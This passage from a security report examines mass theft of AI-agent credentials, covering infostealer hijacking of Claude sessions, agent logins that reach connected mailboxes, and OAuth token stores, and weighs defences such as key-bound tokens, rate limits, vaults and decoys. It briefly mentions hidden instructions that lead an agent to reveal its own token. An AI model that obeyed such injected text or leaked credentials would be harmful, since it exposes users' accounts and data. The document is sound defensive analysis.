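OpenAI is missing from the table because it uses a different, encrypted kind of token. Okta found 2,937 of these encrypted tokens, most from OpenAI. It also found 24 working API keys, which let a program use an AI service at the owner's expense.

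The first two rows and Amazon's cover far more than AI, since each of those companies uses one login for all its services. Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but this seems to depend largely on counting every Google login as AI-related. Anthropic's tokens, which are more specific to AI, were on 6.9% of the machines, and 29% of those tokens were unexpired.

Those percentages don't apply to computer users in general, because every machine in the sample was already infected and the seller chose which data to give away, perhaps keeping the most valuable for paying customers. Okta doesn't separate work accounts from personal ones in these counts, and several tokens may belong to one person. An unexpired token may be useless because the user has logged out, the provider has cancelled the session, or an employer accepts logins only from approved network addresses.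 Okta, which sells a product that detects stolen sessions, doesn't report trying to log in with any of the tokens.

The victims in a collection like this work for many employers, which increases the total exposure. If it contained working agent logins for 100 people at 100 different firms, each like the imaginary one, the thief could reach 1.3 million records, because the victims' access would not overlap. A hundred victims at a single firm would expose only about 198,000 records. When the victims are spread across 100 firms, though, each firm would see just one compromised employee.

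### From the agent's login to the mail behind it

If Ana has connected her mailbox to an agent, the agent's vendor stores the mailbox token, and her browser holds only a session with the vendor. A thief who copies that session can open the agent as Ana and ask it to search her mail. The vendor's program then presents the stored token to the mail provider, as it does for her. The thief never sees the token or has to pass the mail provider's login, so a second factor on the mailbox does not help.

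Someone who takes over a Claude account might reach past chats, uploaded files, and connected Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar, Slack and GitHub accounts (Cyber Security News, 2026). How much the attacker gets depends on which accounts the user has connected, what each connection permits, and whether the agent asks for approval or a fresh login before using them.

Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* describes how employees could connect a personal Claude account to company systems without the company's knowledge or approval. The company's software could not identify which Claude account had made the connection. Anyone who stole the login to a personal account could then reach company files through it.

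Thieves often have an easier route than going through the agent, though. Okta's sample had 56 times as many unexpired Google tokens as Anthropic ones, and a working Google session may open Gmail and Drive directly. The agent's session is most useful when the thief has no working session for the mailbox itself, or when one agent login gives access to several services.

### The thefts of Claude sessions

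In August 2026, Anthropic told some users that a thief had taken over their Claude sessions. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the notice. Ordinary infostealers had infected the users' computers, in some cases perhaps long before, and copied passwords and login cookies of every kind. Someone then started "picking the Claude sessions out of what it collected". Anthropic identified five families of malware on Windows and one on a small number of Macs, and said it had no reason to think the infections came through Claude.

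The thief used the accounts mainly to consume AI capacity the victims had paid for. Some users saw their usage limits refill and then drain while they were not using Claude. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains that a thief could also spend a user's prepaid credits and trigger further purchases if the user had switched on automatic top-ups. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised.

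Neither Paganini nor Malwarebytes gives a number of victims or reports that the thief read anyone's connected mail or files, though Malwarebytes warns that data in the accounts could be useful for fraud. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because heavy use of an account is much easier to notice than a few questions about its owner's mail. Ending the sessions did not remove malware from the computers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* quotes the company as saying that if the malware is still there, "your next login session could be stolen the same way."

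## Controls on the total taken across users, and the evidence for them

Cleaning an infected computer or ending a stolen session protects one account. An attacker who collects from many accounts can take at most

usable tokens × records each token can read per hour × hours until someone stops the theft

The real total is usually lower, because accounts overlap and a thief eventually runs out of records. Some controls reduce one of these three factors directly. Others make a thief less likely to get every token at once, or reveal the theft sooner.

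### How a copied token fails

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe an alternative to the bearer token: an access token that works only alongside a private key. If Ana's agent vendor and her mail provider both supported it, a request would go as follows:

1. The vendor's program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for an access token, it sends the public key in a message signed with the private one.
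2. The authorization server links the new token to that public key.
3. For every call to the mail server, the program signs a new proof. This states the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The mail server checks that the signature is valid, that the proof matches this request and this token, and that the key is the one linked to the token.

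A thief who copies only the token cannot produce a proof, so the mail server refuses the request. Signing with a different key also fails, because that key doesn't match the token. A copied proof works only for the same type of request to the same address, and the server should accept it for only seconds or minutes.

The protection is much weaker against an attacker inside the vendor's live system, who may be able to copy the private key along with the tokens. Even if the key sits in hardware that never releases it, the attacker can have the vendor's program sign requests for as long as the program is online. The Klue attacker was in a good position to do this, having added code to the service that connected Klue to its customers. An attacker inside the live system can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them later, unless the data server requires each proof to include a fresh value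 that the server has supplied.

Another gap is that DPoP links refresh tokens to the app's key only for apps that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as a program on a user's laptop. An agent vendor's server normally identifies itself with its own credential instead, so a thief who copies both that credential and the refresh tokens could request new access tokens and link them to the thief's own key. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes linking refresh tokens to the app's key in this case too, including over MCP, but it is one engineer's draft and not yet a standard.

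This protection also depends on data hosts checking for the proof. A server that supports both bearer and key-bound tokens must refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof, but Fett and colleagues expect that a server unaware of DPoP would accept it as an ordinary bearer token.

The evidence that key-bound tokens stop theft comes mainly from the design and from small tests. *Delegation Without Trust* built a broker that sits between agents and their tools and issues tokens that work only for one identified program. The broker refused a replayed token and all 200,000 forged ones. As the researchers expected, it accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim program's identity. The best evidence from a real theft supports a simpler restriction, which is to accept requests only from approved network addresses. Okta's Salesforce system refused the stolen Drift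 token because the request came from an unapproved address.

### One service per token

A token can also name the service that may accept it. *OAuth Resource Indicators* (Campbell, 2020) describes how an app tells the authorization server where it intends to use a token. The server writes that destination into the token so that other services reject it. This stops a malicious calendar service from using the token it receives to read the same user's contacts. If one host serves many companies, the destination should also identify the company, so that a token for one company's records does not work for another's.

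None of this stops someone who steals tokens from the token store, and the refresh tokens there are broader than the access tokens. If Ana lets an agent use her calendar and contacts, the agent can get an access token for only the calendar, but the refresh token covers both. Fett and colleagues add that restricting tokens by destination has proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments".

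In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), *Authorization* (2026) requires agents to name the intended tool server in every token request, whether or not the authorization server supports the feature. It still bans forwarding a user's token: tool servers must not "accept or transit any other tokens".

The ban may create another store of tokens to harvest, because a popular tool server that connects to Gmail on behalf of thousands of people may need to keep a Gmail token for each of them. The server can avoid this by making a new token exchange for each request, if the mail provider supports it.

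The same specification makes authorization optional and has clients send access tokens as bearer tokens. Its list of standards does not include DPoP. An agent can follow the specification fully and still hold tokens that anyone who copies them can use.

### Splitting up the token store

Separate stores reduce the number of users exposed by one break-in. Suppose the imaginary firm divides its 1,000 staff among ten stores, keeping each team together, and each store has an independent 1% chance of being broken into. The chance of at least one break-in rises to 9.6%, but a break-in at one store exposes 120,000 records instead of all 1,110,000. The chance of losing all ten stores is 1 in 10^20.

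The expected loss rises slightly, from 11,100 records to about 12,000, because the company-wide records can now leak through any of the ten stores. Splitting the store still protects against a very large loss in any one year, but that protection disappears if the ten stores share an administrator's password or the same flaw.

A vendor could go further and let each customer keep its own tokens. A thief would then have to break into each customer separately to copy their tokens, but small customers may protect their stores less well than a specialist would. If the chance of theft doubled to 2% per store, the expected loss would roughly double. The vendor's program would still need to use the tokens, so an attacker who controlled it could send requests through every customer's store, and each store would treat them as coming from the approved app.

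### A vault between the model and the credential

A vault can also keep credentials away from the language model and any code it writes. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested one such product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The agent's code names a connection, such as GitHub, and sends a request. The vault adds the credential outside the agent's environment, and only if the request goes to the address configured for that connection.

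The researchers ran 16 checks from inside the environment where the agent's code runs, and all gave the expected result. They searched its settings, files and outgoing requests for credentials, and sent requests to three services that repeat back whatever they receive. They found no credentials, but a request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the vault was supplying one. A connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the key did not leak.

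This is useful evidence of protection against one attack, in which a hidden instruction makes the agent reveal its own token. It is much weaker evidence of protection against harvesting from many users. All five researchers work for Corvic, which makes the vault. They did not check how the vault stores tokens or whether it keeps each customer's data separate, which are the properties that matter if a thief breaks into the vault itself.

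Kenney and colleagues also used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault attaches a powerful credential to a request whether or not the request is harmful.

### Hours and records per hour

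Suppose a thief has 700 working tokens and reads 10,000 records an hour with each for 240 hours. The total is

700 × 10,000 × 240 = 1.68 billion records

If the data host limits each token to 500 records an hour and someone revokes them all after 24 hours, the total is

700 × 500 × 24 = 8.4 million records

The 700 tokens and ten days are loosely based on the Drift theft, but the reading rates are invented. Slower reading cuts the loss by a factor of 20 and faster revocation by a factor of 10, for a 200-fold reduction overall.

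Short token lifetimes are meant to reduce the hours during which a thief can use a stolen token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them. Even with short lifetimes, a thief who can use the refresh token can get another access token when the first expires. MCP requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for apps that cannot keep a secret, but this rule does not cover the typical agent vendor's server.

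Long tasks make it harder to limit an agent's access, partly because agents may need more permissions as they go, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out. Under the July 2026 specification, an agent asking for more access should request the new scopes together with those it requested before. This avoids losing access halfway through a task, but permissions tend to accumulate.

Revocation also works on refresh tokens, so it can end a theft that short token lifetimes only interrupt. But it has to reach every copy of the authority. Surapani and colleagues list sub-agents, cached data and calls waiting to run as unsolved cases, and find revocation particularly weak when it has to pass between organisations.

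A company can also revoke access before any theft. Microsoft now offers a way to find apps connected to Salesforce that nobody has used for a long time, such as 90 days. That period is hard to choose. Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025 and the theft took place in August, so a 90-day rule would not yet have flagged the token.

Limits on how fast records can be read slow a thief even before anyone notices the theft. The thief who broke into Cloudflare's support cases exported their text in just over three minutes. A limit of 500 records an hour would have allowed about 25 records in that time. But Salesloft did not revoke the token until three days later, and by then the thief could have read another 36,000 records at that rate. A limit mainly gives defenders time to respond, so it does little good if they don't use that time.

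An hourly limit also protects large databases better than small accounts. At the imaginary firm, where each user can reach 13,000 records, a thief limited to 500 an hour could still take them all in 26 hours. The limit can't be very strict if companies use the app for legitimate bulk work, such as backups or importing a new customer's data.

Limits inside the agent have similar weaknesses. Gao and colleagues note that a malicious tool can act only when a user's request calls it, so a weather tool can act only when someone asks about the weather. If the tool then uses up the permitted number of calls, the agent stops with an error, which may alert the user. But the limit applies to one request by one user, so a popular tool gets the same allowance from everyone who uses it.

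### Why 700 obedient tokens can still take millions

In the second calculation, every token stays within its limit of 500 records an hour, so each customer's counter looks acceptable, yet the thief takes 8.4 million records in a day. The per-user limit caps how many records the thief can take from each user's access, but not how many users' access the thief can exploit.

To limit the sum, someone has to add up what the same app reads through all its tokens. The data host is best placed to do this, and would need several things:

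- It must link every request to the app that made it, not only to the user or customer whose token the app used.
- All its servers must update a shared count quickly enough to stop a fast export.
- It must count records rather than requests. Salesforce returns up to 2,000 records at a time, so five requests are enough to read 10,000.
- It needs a rule for what happens at the limit, and for who may raise it.

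Suppose honest use of the app averages 20 records an hour for each of the 700 customers, or 14,000 in total. An app-wide limit of 50,000 an hour would leave room for busy periods and hold the day's loss to at most 1.2 million records, compared with 8.4 million under the individual limits alone. But a thief who uses up the shared allowance also cuts off the 700 honest customers. An app that connects to nine platforms, as Klue did, would have nine separate counts unless the platforms shared them.

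Limiting total exposure is harder because each record counts only once, so the counter must track which records it has already released. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that does this for a single approved task. The gateway gives every fact an identifier and limits how many different facts the task may release, even if the agent rephrases its queries, splits them into pages or passes them to other agents.

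Counting queries does not measure everything a thief can infer by combining the answers. Under *FactGate*'s default limit of 128 successful new queries, an agent can still recover a hidden 64-bit number in 64 queries by repeatedly asking which half of the remaining range contains it.

Each newly approved task also gets a fresh allowance, so *FactGate* leaves it to whoever approves tasks to limit the total taken over several days. Similarly, a thief who can start an approved task from each of 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 allowances. A shared allowance would limit the total across accounts, but the gateway would then need a rule for whose work stops when the allowance runs out.

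### What each party can see

The host, the agent's vendor and the customer each see a different part of a harvest.

| Observer | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data host, such as Salesforce | Every request an app makes on that platform, for all customers | What the user asked the agent to do, and what the app reads on other platforms |
| Agent vendor | Its users' requests, the model's tool calls, and hostile text that reaches many users | Requests that a thief sends directly to the data host with a copied token |
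| Single customer | Its own logs, its staff's habits, and whether it still uses the app | Whether the same queries are reaching hundreds of other customers |

Salesforce noticed the suspicious Klue traffic and alerted the vendor, while Okta found the attempts on its own system only after hearing about the Drift theft. At 23andMe, the clearest sign was a change in the share of logins that failed across the site, which no single customer could have seen.

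Pooling customers' activity makes theft spread across them easier to detect. Suppose an app normally reads 100 records an hour for each customer, with a standard deviation (the typical variation from hour to hour) of 50. If a thief reads an extra 50 records an hour from one customer, normal variation hides the theft. If the thief does this to all 700 customers, the app's total rises by 35,000 records an hour. When customers' activity varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is 50 × √700, or about 1,320, so the theft raises the total more than 26 standard deviations above normal.

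Real customers do not act independently. Many are busiest on Monday mornings and at the end of the month, which would weaken the signal. A thief could also weaken it by using a few tokens at a time, but the harvest would then take longer.

A single customer can still get a better view of what apps do with its own data. Microsoft worked with Salesforce to show customers which app made each call and what permissions the app held. Microsoft's software can also alert customers when an app connects from a new address or reads a new kind of record. These features require Salesforce's event monitoring product, and Microsoft sells the software that analyses the results.

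Sharing warning signs between companies also creates errors. Microsoft published network addresses associated with the thefts, then removed some after discovering that two belonged to a researcher studying attacks.

### Decoys

A company can plant false credentials that no honest program has any reason to use. If someone tries one, the company learns that a thief has been reading its data. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, calculate the chance of detection when an attacker leaks one credential chosen at random from *m* real ones and *k* decoys:

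P(detection) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the chance that the detector misses a decoy. With three real credentials, seven decoys and a perfect detector, the chance of detection is 70%. That chance falls sharply if the attacker can tell which credentials are real, for example from a nearby note identifying the one that connects to the database.

Cloudflare's stolen support cases contained 104 real tokens. If Cloudflare had planted ten convincing decoys among them, a thief who tried one token at random would have had a 9% chance of setting off an alarm, rising to 87% for a thief who tried 20. But Cloudflare found no sign that anyone used the real tokens, so the decoys might well have triggered no alarm, and the thief would still have had the data.

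Decoy records, such as invented customers, could raise the alarm earlier because a thief would trigger it just by reading one. A bulk export would almost certainly include some, but a legitimate backup would too, and the invented customers would distort sales reports unless staff excluded them. Decoys work best where people normally open records one at a time.

Chauhan and Revankar also tested a monitor that adds up signs of leakage over a conversation into a score. It caught slow leaks that checks of each reply missed. The test used only 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, and the score is an estimate, not a firm limit on what has leaked. The monitor follows one conversation at a time, so catching a thief who took one small piece from each of many users would require a monitor that combined their conversations.

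### The price of pooled logs

Detecting such a thief requires a log that connects what different people asked and read. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain the user's task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data the agent retrieved and details from its tokens, which makes the log a valuable target. Managers at the imaginary firm could also use a full log of agent activity to see which employees had read about parental leave or looked up the complaints procedure.

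They suggest encrypting sensitive fields, restricting the purposes for which people may use the log, and deleting entries after a set period. A host could also keep only hourly totals for each app, which are enough to detect the sudden rise of 35,000 records and reveal little about any one person. But the host could not tell from these totals whether 20 users read the same file or 20 different ones, so it could not measure total exposure. It also could not tell the victims of a theft which records the thief took.

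The problem grows when several organisations are involved. Each can usually reconstruct what happened on its own systems, but Surapani and colleagues find no reliable way to combine these reconstructions. A vendor, a data host and a customer may each hold part of the evidence and have legal reasons not to share it.

### What current products and standards lack

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, checks four widely used agent systems against eight security requirements. The researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 MCP specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements. MCP did better, as the table shows. The table's middle column gives the main way each requirement would help against harvesting.

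| Requirement | Main effect on a harvest | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to a person's grant | Easier investigation | Partial |
| Narrow the authority each time an agent passes it on | Fewer records per session | Absent |
| Make tokens work only for one program | Fewer usable stolen tokens | Partial |
| Issue short-lived tokens | Fewer hours | Met |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | Fewer hours | Partial or absent |
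| Revoke authority quickly everywhere | Fewer hours | Partial or absent |
| Keep a complete log that nobody can secretly alter | Earlier detection and easier investigation | Partial or absent |
| Enforce permissions outside the model | A misled agent stays within its grant | Partial |

Three entries read "partial or absent" because two tables in the paper rate MCP differently. The paper's rating for short-lived tokens is also generous, because MCP only recommends them and makes authorization itself optional. The other three products do not claim to be authorization systems, so a developer can add the missing controls. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that provides those controls.

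Actual installations may fall short of the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP tool servers on the public internet. More than 40% offered their tools without a login. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers the researchers tested had at least one flaw in how they identified users.

The researchers also compared nine existing standards and techniques with the eight requirements, and none covered them all. Their broker combines several of the nine and took about 2.6 millionths of a second to check each request. That is fast enough to use, but companies would have to agree on a common format and run the extra service.

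None of the eight requirements limits the total taken across users. A product could satisfy all of them and still let an attacker inside the vendor's system read the full allowance of every customer. Surapani and colleagues come closer with a requirement to limit what an agent can learn from many permitted calls together. They checked ten families of security mechanisms against it and found that two partly meet it and eight do not meet it at all. The requirement applies to one task at a time. *FactGate* shows that a gateway can enforce part of it, but limiting the total across users would also require adding up their tasks.

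### Narrower users or a limit on the whole app

A company with a limited budget may have to choose between tightening each user's permissions and building a limit across all of them.

Tighter permissions work from the first request, without a pooled log or knowledge of what normal traffic looks like. In 2,000 simulated cases, the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* reduced the number of actions a compromised sub-agent could take from 8,100 to an average of 1.5. This result follows from giving each sub-agent only what its task required, but it also means that the damage one sub-agent can do no longer grows with the size of the company. Each file can also leak through fewer readers.

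The best reply is that small amounts add up. A thief who can use a million people's tokens can steal a million records by taking one from each person. Tasks also repeat, so a token that is narrow today may give access to different records tomorrow. And a vendor that needs to serve all its customers at any hour must be able to obtain authority for all of them, however narrow each token is, so an attacker who controls the vendor's system gains that ability too.

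A central limit applies directly to the total taken across users, whether the thief has ten tokens or 700, and it doesn't depend on every customer setting permissions well. Many of Klue's customers had given the same app different levels of access, but one limit at Salesforce could have slowed the theft from all of them.

A central limit, however, treats all records as equal. If each of Cloudflare's 104 exposed tokens was in a separate support case, a thief who could search for those cases directly could read them all within 13 minutes at 500 records an hour. Those reads would barely count towards an app-wide limit of 50,000. Permissions that kept a website chatbot away from old support cases would have protected all the tokens. The central counter is also the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise, because an attacker who gains control of it can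 raise the limit for everyone, and a false alarm can stop work at hundreds of companies.
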